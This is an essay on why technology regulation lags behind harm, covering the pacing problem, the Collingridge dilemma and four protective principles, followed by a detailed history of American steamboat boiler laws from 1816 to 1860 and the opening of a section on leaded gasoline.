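# Why Technology Outruns Governance, and What Protection Can Mean Beyond Domination and Control

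## Why rules lag behind technology, and four principles for protection

Technology governance consists of the laws, standards, inspections, insurance terms, professional norms and company rules that limit how people build and use a technology. Writers on the subject have long complained that it arrives late. New technologies can quickly extend what people can do, while the rules that would make them safe take years to write and more years to work. These writers often add that the people who profit from a technology have reason to keep the rules away. If both claims are true, people will usually suffer harm from a new technology for some time before anyone protects them.

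Four dates help measure how far rules lag behind a technology. The first use is when someone puts the technology to work outside the workshop or laboratory. The first serious harm is when it kills, injures or ruins people on a scale that their contemporaries could have noticed. The first rule is the first binding limit that a legislature, agency or professional body sets in response. The first effective rule is the first one that measurably reduces the harm. People often treat the last two as the same, but a statute that nobody enforces or that addresses the wrong cause does not reduce the harm. The lag that matters to the public runs from the first serious harm to the first effective rule.

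Choosing the dates takes some judgment, because observers disagree about what counts as serious harm, and a fall in deaths after a new law may be due more to better materials than to the law. Still, the dates make the claims testable. The claim about lag fails for any technology that had an effective rule before serious harm or soon after it. The claim about interest fails where the people who profited asked for the rule, or where nobody fought the rule and it still came late.

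### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars worry that technology changes faster than law and oversight can follow, which they call the pacing problem. Larry Downes stated it as a law in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, which Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, quotes on the blog Technology Liberation Front: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) examines the problem at book length. Marchant's chapter divides it into two parts. First, legislators write statutes as though the technology and the science around it will stand still. Second, legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, so the gap would widen even if inventors kept to a steady pace.

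American air pollution law shows how rules can fall behind. In 1990 Congress set a series of increasingly strict duties for states whose air held too much ozone. It tied these duties to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. The agency changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer matched it, and much litigation followed. Food law took longer to catch up. A 1958 amendment known as the Delaney Clause banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of possible carcinogens. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused, and Congress did not update the statute until 1996. The outdated law was too strict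 in this case, so lag does not always mean too little protection.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can control a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

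Thierer treats this Collingridge dilemma as a version of the pacing problem that puts more stress on social habits and implies a remedy, which is to control the technology while it is young. He links that remedy to the precautionary principle, the view that developers should prove an innovation harmless before they may release it, and he complains that its supporters seldom say in detail what they would do. But a faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, while even one that could act overnight would still face the dilemma, because the dilemma comes from a lack of knowledge. Collingridge also did not rely on early bans. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and favoring decisions that people can later correct. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones because they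 make it easier to change course.

### Five causes of delay

Harm usually has to happen before anyone understands it. Suppose a new engine kills someone on one journey in a hundred. The chance that it completes 300 journeys without a death is still about 5 percent, so an owner with that record can honestly but wrongly believe the engine is safe. Rarer failures stay hidden longer. At a risk of one in 10,000 journeys, and 100 journeys a year, the average wait for the first death is a century. If traffic then grows a hundredfold, the average wait falls to a year. Slow poisons are even harder to detect, because the illness appears years after exposure and other causes of the same illness make it difficult to count the cases due to the poison.

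Costs also fall on people other than those who choose to impose them. Economists call these costs externalities. An owner who pays for fuel and repairs, but not for injured bystanders, will run a machine harder than one who pays for all three. The losses tend to be spread thinly over many bystanders, while the gains go to a few people, who find it much easier to organize.

The third cause is that lawmaking takes a roughly fixed time while capability compounds. If a capability doubles every d years and a rule takes T years from first draft to enforcement, the technology will be 2^(T/d) times as capable when the rule is enforced as it was when drafting began. If lawmaking takes six years, the factor is 8 with a doubling every two years and 64 with a doubling every year. Six years is a realistic delay. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's business conduct in 2001, it was judging events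 six years old, a gap that it said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry." Agencies have also slowed down because each new rule needs more analysis to survive a challenge in court. Administrative lawyers call this slowdown ossification.

This arithmetic calls for caution because harm does not necessarily double when capability does, and the time needed to make a law can vary. Legislators can act within months when the people who want a law have influence with them. The foreword to the volume by Marchant and colleagues describes the Luddites, skilled English weavers who in November 1811 began smashing the automated machines that were ruining their livelihoods. By the following spring, Parliament had made machine-breaking a hanging offense.

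Money already spent also makes a technology hard to change. Firms build factories around it, workers learn it, customers buy whatever fits it, and towns come to depend on the wages. Each of these makes changing course more expensive and adds people who would have to pay. A safety feature that would have cost little at the design stage now requires rebuilding thousands of machines, and the industry has revenue to spend on lobbyists who make that argument. This is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it explains why learning about a technology's effects so often fails to settle the matter.

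Finally, rivals fear moving first. Two trucking firms may each be willing to fit speed limiters if the other does the same. A firm that fits them alone would deliver later and lose customers, so both wait, even though both would prefer safer roads. A rule that binds them equally removes this fear, which is why firms sometimes ask for regulation, but rival states have no common legislature that could impose such a rule on them.

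### Ignorance and interest

Rules can lag behind technology because nobody knows of the harm, or because those who know have not yet had time to act. They can also lag because people who know of the harm gain by letting it continue.

A firm makes a solvent that earns it $10 million a year, before counting leaks at its plant. The leaks cost the firm $4 million a year in lost material and sick workers, and they cost the town downstream another $26 million in illness and ruined wells. The firm's private gain exceeds its private cost, so it comes out $6 million a year ahead. But the social cost, which includes the firm's own, is $30 million, so society as a whole is $20 million a year worse off.

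The delay is innocent until someone traces the illness to the leaks, and a good study might end it. After the study, a rule that stopped production would still cost the firm $6 million a year. The firm can therefore rationally spend up to that much each year on lobbyists and lawyers to prevent the rule, and more knowledge will not end the delay. Charging the firm for the wells would end it, because even $7 million a year would turn the firm's profit into a loss.

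To tell the two kinds of delay apart, historians need to find out what the people in charge knew and when, from sources such as internal tests, letters, and warnings from doctors. The distinction is sometimes unclear, because a firm with $6 million a year at stake has little reason to pay for research that would reveal the harm, so its ignorance is partly its own doing.

### Objections to the story of lagging law

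Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard, rejects the idea that technology advances under its own force. *The Ethics of Invention* (Jasanoff, 2016) starts from the idea that technology "rules us as much as laws do," while citizens and their representatives mostly leave it unchallenged. She told Mother Jones, in *Technological Innovation Doesn't Have to Make Us Less Human*, that people who let technology decide the future grow less careful about harmful designs and less alert to the inequalities that come with them. In the same piece, she objects to scientists who assume that regulators will deal with the consequences, and to lawyers who wait for scientists to give them the facts. On this view, treating the gap between law and technology as natural excuses inaction, because it means nobody has to answer for the decision to go ahead.

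To show how deep the habit goes, Jasanoff recalls in *Governing innovation* that she asked a Harvard Law School seminar in the spring of 2009 whether they would ever say no to an innovation. The country was in a recession that unregulated financial products had helped to cause, yet the class fell silent and one student shook his head. *The Social Costs of Innovation*, a text on industrial property, criticizes jurists in particular for dismissing any interference with technology as "law lag," a temporary condition, and so never asking whether the technology is desirable.

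According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* (2016), however, Jasanoff does hold that ethical deliberation has fallen behind technology. She attributes this partly to technological determinism, here meaning a half-conscious belief that innovation is good in itself and should go as far as it can. She disputes the explanation for the lag. Her objection is strongest where delay is caused by people's interests, because people can shorten that kind of delay. It is weaker where the cause is ignorance, since a change of attitude would not have helped the owner of the engine with 300 safe journeys predict what would happen on the next one.

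The abstract of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* presents law, science and technology as jointly making the world that people then take for granted, and rejects the picture of law as a follower. Patent law, for example, determines which inventions are profitable. Governments also subsidized the railroads and high-performance computing, as Bennett Moses points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), and required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilization. Law is therefore present as new technologies develop, but the rule that reduces a particular harm often comes late, and only this narrower claim about delay is worth testing.

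Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, also distrusts the image of a race, because it treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress. She prefers to ask what kind of problem a new technology creates, and finds four:

- People may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new conduct.
- They may not know how an existing rule applies to it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
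- The reason behind an existing rule may have disappeared.

Plenty of inventions create none of these problems. Her example is the electric can opener.

Many lawyers hope to avoid all four through technology-neutral drafting, which writes rules about conduct or effects rather than a particular device. Bennett Moses thinks this can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee fair results from later ones, and that wording loose enough to survive every change weakens some laws in practice. Her chapter in the Marchant volume also criticizes rules made for one technology, because they leave gaps, multiply legal regimes, go out of date and may favor narrow groups. She looks instead to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to revise the wording after enactment. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) supports this emphasis with a small 2024 survey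 of 29 European experts on AI policy, very few of them from industry. The panel agreed that the durability of AI regulation will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope. The survey measured opinion rather than outcomes, but it is one more reason to date the first effective rule separately from the first rule.

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, a Harvard law journal article of January 2026, makes the most direct case against the usual remedy, arguing that lawmakers should do less. Dickinson sees a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, hailed the printing press as a "divine art" before coming to see it as a threat. Members of the US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024. Yet he argues that the general law of contract, property, crime and tort (compensation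 for wrongful harm) already covers most of what people fear, and that judges can extend it case by case. Rules rushed out for each new technology tend to protect the largest firms, which can afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson explains this pattern with the economist Mancur Olson's point that a few firms with much at stake organize better than a public whose members each have little at stake. Bad rules then stay in force because laws are hard to change once passed.

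The Delaney Clause supports his point that a specific rule can age badly. But the argument from organized interests supports both sides, because firms strong enough to bend a new rule in their favor are also strong enough to postpone one that would cost them money. Tort law, for its part, compensates only people who can show who hurt them and how. The townspeople with ruined wells might manage that, but someone with a slightly raised risk of disease from a product that everyone used for thirty years probably could not. General law therefore works well for sudden harms when it is obvious who caused them, but poorly for harms that are slow and thinly spread.

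### Containment and four principles

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, gives the best-known recent version of this worry in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Bhaskar. The book defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that anyone can contain AI or synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, because almost every basic technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and has spread. Profit, rivalry between states and an open research culture now encourage the same spread, and no company or country will readily give up such powers alone. Their first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but they end it by insisting that containment must be possible.

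Another cause of delay, which falls somewhere between ignorance and self-interest, is what Suleyman calls pessimism aversion. He recalls a seminar at which a professor warned that cheap DNA synthesizers could let a single person make a deadly pathogen. The audience raised doubts, refused to accept the point and went out to dinner, and Suleyman admits that he went along with them.

The historical part of their case is weaker than it looks, since a technology that people abandoned early never became "foundational" and so isn't counted. The dilemma they draw from it is harder to dismiss. If the technologies stay open, someone may cause a catastrophe, but controls strict enough to prevent that may lead the state to watch everyone all the time. A controller able to contain everything could dominate everyone, meaning it would have the power to interfere with them at will without answering to anybody.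 Four principles describe how to protect people without such a controller.

**Bounded objectives.** A bounded objective is a goal with a limit on how much people or machines seek, how hard they pursue it or what means they may use. A sales team told to sell 1,000 policies and stop has less reason to deceive its last customer than a team told to sell as many as it can. A ban on calling people at night restricts the team's methods without changing its sales target. Choosing and enforcing a limit is difficult. A team can stay within its sales limit and still sell harmful policies, and a competitor without a limit may take its business.

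**Aligned incentives.** Incentives are aligned when those who create a risk gain by reducing it. If the solvent firm had to pay the town's full $26 million, it would face the same costs as society, so it would repair the leaks wherever the repair cost less than the damage. Liability, taxes and insurance premiums that fall with a better safety record all work this way, but they depend on somebody measuring the harm and collecting the money. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying has much less reason to reduce the risk.

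**Layered fail-safes.** A fail-safe brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, like a train brake that clamps shut when it loses air pressure. Engineers often layer several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called defense in depth. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 emergencies, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. But a single flood or careless crew can disable all three, which is called a common-cause failure, and the true figure may then be much closer to one in 100.

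**Institutional adaptation.** Rules, and the bodies responsible for them, need to change as evidence arrives, whether it calls for more restriction or less. Legislators can attach a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it, or they can order regular reviews. In 1990, California told carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles by model year 1998 and scheduled a review every two years. The reviews let the state adjust to what carmakers could build, but they also brought repeated delays, uncertainty and some strategic behavior. Marchant and colleagues note that legislators often renew laws with sunset clauses without looking carefully at the old text.

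### The choice of cases

This report tests the claim about lag and the four principles against eight cases, chosen for their different outcomes. They are American steamboat boilers, leaded gasoline, the 1946 plan for a single international owner of atomic energy, nuclear reactors, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), automated trading, AI systems with bounded objectives, and the rules for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). In some cases, people waited decades for protection. Rules for recombinant DNA came before harm, and the 1946 plan never took effect.

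That variety helps to reveal mechanisms, such as whether a delay ended when knowledge arrived or only when somebody's costs changed. It cannot show how often rules lag, just as a doctor who studies fifty sick people and fifty healthy ones cannot conclude that half the population is sick. The historical record is also lopsided, because historians of regulation have little to write about technologies that never hurt anyone.

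## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1860

Steamboat boilers, closed iron vessels in which a fire turned water into steam, often burst on American rivers in the early nineteenth century. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. The first deadly explosion came on June 9, 1816, when a column of scalding water hit the crew of the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress passed the first federal safety law 22 years later, in 1838, but it changed little. The first effective law came in 1852, 36 years after the *Washington* disaster, and explosions then fell sharply.

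Nobody kept complete records of the deaths. The historian Louis Hunter estimated about 3,270 from 1816 to 1848. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions over the same years, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. About four in five explosions happened on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries).

### How a boiler fails

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. These engines were crude and burned a lot of fuel, but they suited the American West, which had plenty of wood but little capital and few skilled mechanics. A typical western steamboat came to carry a row of up to seven boilers, each about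 32 feet long and 42 inches in diameter, with quarter-inch wrought-iron walls. Two pipes called flues ran through the water inside each boiler and carried hot gas from the fire.

The stress around the circumference of such a shell equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the wall thickness. At 110 psi, a shell 42 inches in diameter with a quarter-inch wall is under a stress of 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25), or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If rust eats away half the wall's thickness, the stress doubles. Sound, cool iron could bear the load, but iron loses most of its strength when it glows red.

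Most explosions happened at or near a landing. Captains kept the fires burning during stops so they could leave without waiting to raise steam again. But the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water that boiled away wasn't replaced. Passengers also crowded to one side, which tilted the boat and drained water from the higher boilers into the lower ones through the pipes that joined them. Once the water fell below the top of a flue, the fire heated the exposed metal until ordinary steam pressure could tear it. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that, of 23 known explosions on British steamers, 19 happened while the vessel was stopping or just as its engines started.

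A tear in the boiler shell could destroy a whole boat because of the hot water inside. At 110 psi, water stays liquid up to about 344°F. If the shell tears and the pressure drops, about a seventh of water that hot turns to steam almost at once, expanding to some 1,600 times its liquid volume.

The main safeguard was the safety valve, a plug that a weighted lever held shut until steam pressure lifted it. Crews could hang more weight on the lever to gain speed, and some did because they overestimated what the boiler could take. Low water was a common-cause failure that neither the valve nor the steam gauge guarded against. When the water was low, the iron could get hot enough to fail at a pressure that even a properly set valve allowed, and the Senate committee noted that gauges had often shown normal pressure, or less, just before an explosion.

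### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House asked Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, to look into the causes. He sent two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them and said that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had begun its own inquiry. He agreed to fund about $1,500 of experiments, which historians regard as the first federal research grant.

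Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested the theories of the time. They built a small glass boiler, so they could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. They blew up other boilers in a quarry outside the city.

The team found that water inside a boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to the popular theory that hydrogen formed this way and exploded. When they pumped water into overheated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. Under another theory, the water should have flashed into vapor and burst the boiler. The team also burst a boiler by raising the pressure slowly, although Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion.

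They also tested fusible plugs, which French law required. These were made of an alloy meant to melt at a set temperature and let steam escape or sound an alarm. Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its composition and made it less reliable. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure.

The Institute sent Congress its findings in 1836, along with proposals for inspection, minimum standards and penalties. Few people on the rivers read them, because the printers made only 500 copies besides the version in the Institute's journal. Even the Senate committee of 1840 still blamed explosions partly on spray that turned to steam when it met overheated vapor. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the study in a report that ran to 10,000 copies.

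In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), computer scientist Nancy Leveson explains why boiler explosions kept increasing even after engineers had fitted safety valves and fusible plugs. The engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices. After an explosion, people usually blamed the owner or operator and seldom the designer. Leveson compares this history to that of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software. The machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the company finally put hardware safeguards back.

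The lesson applies best to devices that target one supposed cause, and less to a pressure test, which exposes a weak boiler whatever has weakened it. In 1817 Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel that could not say why boilers exploded but proposed that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked, and that inspectors test boilers under pressure, much as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the proposal. Congress adopted a pressure test 35 years later, when engineers still did not fully understand how boilers made steam, so ignorance explains only part of the delay.

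### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in early 1838, but the House hesitated. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 120 people, perhaps more than 180, and the House then passed the bill. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law that July. Congress amended it so heavily in 1852 that the two acts have little in common.

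| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | People whom a district judge named when an owner applied | Two local inspectors in each listed district, under nine supervisors whom the President appointed |
| Pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | Salaries of $200 to $2,000 a year |
| Boiler check | A "thorough examination" every six months, with no criteria | A yearly test with water at 1.5 times working pressure |
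| Working pressure | No limit | 110 psi for a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate; others rated by their strength against it |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful" men of the owner's choice | A yearly license, which inspectors could revoke |
| Safety valves | Crew to open them at every stop; $200 fine | Inspectors could put one out of the crew's reach; fine and up to 18 months in prison for overloading |
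| Water supply | No rule | Enough to stay four inches above the flues, moving or stopped |
| Materials | No rule | Wrought-iron plates stamped with maker and quality |

The first problem with the 1838 act was that inspectors depended on fees from the owners whose boats they inspected, a conflict of interest that has come up again with the auditors AI companies hire. An inspector who failed many boats could expect fewer applications. The Senate committee found that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, relying on what the boat's master told them, and that the law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal. An 1848 House bill, which survives in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, would have required two disinterested witnesses at each inspection.

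Congress chose a more thorough remedy in 1852. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on tonnage, but the money went to the customs office, and the Treasury paid the inspectors. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. One who knowingly signed a false certificate risked a $500 fine and six months in prison. If one board refused a boat a certificate, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the faults.

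The second weakness was the order to open the safety valve at every stop. The feed pumps stopped when the boat did, so opening the valve made water boil away faster with none replacing it, which could uncover the flues. The Senate committee warned that the rule tended to cause the explosions it was meant to prevent. The 1852 act required a supply of water whether or not the boat was moving. In practice this meant a "doctor" pump, driven by its own engine instead of the main shaft.

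The 1838 act also relied on the courts. It made crew members whose negligence killed someone guilty of manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years of hard labor, and it treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. In principle, this gave owners a strong reason to be careful, but people brought few suits, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages. Other owners had insurance, which, as the committee observed, reduced the owner's risk but not the public's.

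Steamboat owners on the East Coast tended to oppose the second law, while many western owners wanted better inspection and licensed engineers. Economists have suggested that licensing freed owners from competing with rivals who hired cheaper, unqualified men. This fits the idea that firms sometimes delay because they fear moving first. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said that steamboat owners were nearly all men of the highest integrity. He added that he had never had an accident, because he always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

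Congress then acted in response to a run of disasters. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. That figure looks too high for boilers alone, since the best data for the western rivers show about 240 explosion deaths in all of 1852.

### Explosions before and after 1852

Those data come from *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a 1994 draft paper by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi. They combined a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew traveled each year. Earlier historians had counted deaths but had no measure of travel to compare them with.

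The rate of boiler explosions fell tenfold, from about 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.0079 in 1852. Over the same period, travel grew from 50 million person-miles a year to 2 billion, so explosions rose from 4 a year to 16. Newspaper readers therefore learned of more and more disasters even though any given trip had become much safer.

The economists then tried to separate the laws' effects from this long trend using regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Their factors were the passage of time, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were and whether the 1852 law was in force. With the other factors held constant, the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower from 1853 onward, and the death rate about 83 percent lower. They never found a detectable effect when they included a similar term for the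 1838 law. When they set the 1852 law's start date to 1848 or 1850 instead, its effect disappeared. A test of whether one equation could fit both periods also pointed to a break. The draft reports a score of 5.31 for this test, though its figures give about 3.9. Both are above the threshold of 2.71.

They also estimated what would have happened without the law by extending the trend from the earlier years to 1860. Multiplying their projected rate for 1853, 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, by the 2,295 million person-miles traveled that year gives about 22 explosions, compared with the 5 that occurred.

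| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Actual explosions | Projected without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| 1854 | 2,333 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| 1855 | 2,419 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| 1856 | 2,619 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 1857 | 2,814 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| 1858 | 2,770 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| 1859 | 2,725 | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Total | 20,752 | 48 | 131 |

The "actual" column contains fractions because the paper gives slightly different rates for 1854 and 1856 in different places. Using its other set of rates, the total is 47. Either way, there were about 83 fewer explosions than there would have been if the old trend had continued.

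A projection like this can show that the trend changed, but not what caused the change. Doctor pumps spread widely just before 1852. Clear glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and boilermakers replaced brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron at about the same time. The patent commissioner's report had just brought the Franklin Institute's findings to a much larger audience. All of these could have reduced explosions in the 1850s without any law. The projection also becomes less reliable the further it runs from the years it is based on, and the gap between the two columns shrinks from 17 explosions in 1853 to 4 in 1860.

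The timing still suggests that the law helped. New equipment usually spreads over several years, whereas explosions fell from 16 to 5 in the law's first year. The law also contributed to the spread of equipment by forcing owners who had put off buying better pumps and gauges to buy them. A stronger test would compare passenger boats with freight boats, which stayed under the old inspection system for many years, but Langlois and colleagues do not separate the two.

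They were responding to the historian John Burke, who argued in 1966 that an unregulated system had failed. In his account, public outcry and scientific expertise slowly overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. The economists answer that the system was steadily getting safer from the start. They are right to correct Burke on the trend, but a falling rate does not mean that owners were doing enough. In the same data, explosions killed about 1,190 people on the western rivers in the eight years to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, although people traveled 70 percent more. Known methods could probably have prevented many of the earlier deaths.

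Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than federal rules did. The evidence for this is weaker, because their equations include no measure of research and few river engineers saw the Institute's results before 1849.

Boilers were only one of the dangers on a steamboat. Scientific American printed an inspector's figures for 1860 in which explosions caused 80 of 474 steamboat deaths and collisions caused 308. Almost all the collision deaths came from the loss of one ship, the *Lady Elgin*, on Lake Michigan.

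### The Evans safety guard

One part of the 1852 program failed. The act required fusible alloy on the boiler flues, and the Treasury preferred to use it in the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which Cadwallader Evans, the son of Oliver Evans, had perfected in 1850. The device used the alloy to detect dangerous heat in the boiler and automatically warn the engineer. It grew out of the same line of work as Bache's enclosed alloy at the Franklin Institute. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts the device's history from Treasury correspondence.

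The guard had passionate supporters, including Captain Thomas Haldeman, who watched the *Knoxville* blow apart at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850. He wrote that a boy had offered Evans's pamphlet on explosions to the boat's engineer that day, and that the engineer had refused it on the grounds that he understood his business. Haldeman wanted Congress to make the guard compulsory and said he would gladly stand over boilers that had one.

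By 1855 the Treasury had put guards on hundreds of boats. Officials saw the guards as insurance against careless or incompetent engineers, and the engineers understood them the same way. The engineers called them "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances" and complained of losing control over their own machinery. They also had technical grounds for objecting, since the guard apparently did not work well. Government and academic chemists spent years trying to make an alloy that melted at the right temperature. In 1859 the engineers began to resist openly, and by the early 1860s the guard had gone out of use.

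It is hard to tell how much of the resistance was pride and how much was sound judgment, because skilled operators have good reason to distrust an unreliable alarm. The explosion rate stayed low while the dispute went on, so pressure tests, water supply and licensing probably contributed more than the alarms to the fall in explosions after 1852. Congress had also left room for correction by requiring the supervising inspectors to meet every year to set rules, and to collect evidence from practical steamboat men on what caused explosions and whether the law needed to change.

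### Boilers on land

The 1852 act covered passenger steamers but exempted ferries and tugs, and it did not apply to boilers in factories, workshops or locomotives. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* described hundreds of high-pressure boilers in the cellars of the magazine's own city, where the authorities had done nothing after a deadly explosion two years earlier. Another writer in Scientific American recalled three steamboat explosions that killed more than 200 people in a single week, said there had been comparatively few since the 1852 law, and recommended a similar law for other boilers. Congress did not pass one, but insurers did some of the work of preventing explosions.

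In 1866 a group of businessmen and engineers founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut. Ordinary insurance had given owners less reason to be careful, but Hartford sold inspection and insurance together. Suppose a boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a year, and an explosion would cost the insurer $10,000. The expected loss is $20 a year. If an $8 inspection cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $5 and the insurer saves $7 after paying for the inspection. This gives the insurer a reason to inspect carefully and to refuse owners who will not make repairs. But an insurer inspects only the boilers that somebody pays to insure, and Hartford recorded about one explosion a day in the United States near the end of the century.

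Britain took a different route to boiler safety. Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam and some well-publicized accidents had slowed its adoption in Britain. A parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, two years after a fatal explosion in London, but Parliament did not act. In 1840 the US Senate committee still described British steamboat passengers as having little legal protection. Private bodies took the lead from the 1850s, when mill owners in Manchester formed an association to inspect its members' boilers and companies began to combine inspection with insurance. Edward Marten, an engineer with one such company, argued for inspection in an 1866 paper to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, which he later reprinted in *On Steam Boiler Explosions and their Records*. In 1882 Parliament passed a law under which officials investigated explosions and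 published their findings.

Britain legislated later than the United States but ended up much safer. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. Per person, the American rate was about 14 times as high. She credits the high standards of design and operation that Britain enforced late in the nineteenth century. A rate per boiler would be a fairer comparison, but a difference in the number of boilers is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

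In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted detailed boiler rules in 1907, and other states began to write their own. Manufacturers then worried that they might have to build the same boiler differently for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to draft a common standard, and the first ASME boiler code was completed in 1914. States and cities adopted the code into law, and engineers have revised it regularly since. Insurance company inspectors did much of the checking. Owners were again paying for their own inspections, this time through their premiums. But unlike the inspectors of 1838, who received $5 for an inspection, an insurer had to pay if a boiler it had passed burst.

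## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2021

Boiler explosions killed people at once and in public, but lead from car exhaust harmed people slowly, mostly when they were small children, and few ever learned of it. Researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead improved gasoline, and leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in February 1923. Federal rules began to reduce the lead in gasoline in the 1970s, about fifty years after scientists first warned the government. The last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars stopped in 2021. Ignorance explains part of the delay, but for four decades the companies that sold the lead also paid for most of the American research on its safety.

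### Engine knock and its remedies

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Squeezing harder gets more work out of each gallon. But with the gasoline of the time, harder squeezing also made the mixture burn too fast, which overheated the cylinder and produced a hammering sound called knock.

Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, described the search for a cure for engine knock in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Adding 3 percent iodine to gasoline worked as well as adding 40 percent benzol, a fuel made from coal. Aniline worked at 2 percent. Nobody could supply enough iodine or aniline, so the team tried one element after another and found that heavy ones tended to work best. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knock at about one-thirteenth of 1 percent. It left deposits on the spark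 plugs, so the team added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

Lead was also cheap. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the work under Kettering, calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and its part-owner DuPont formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive.

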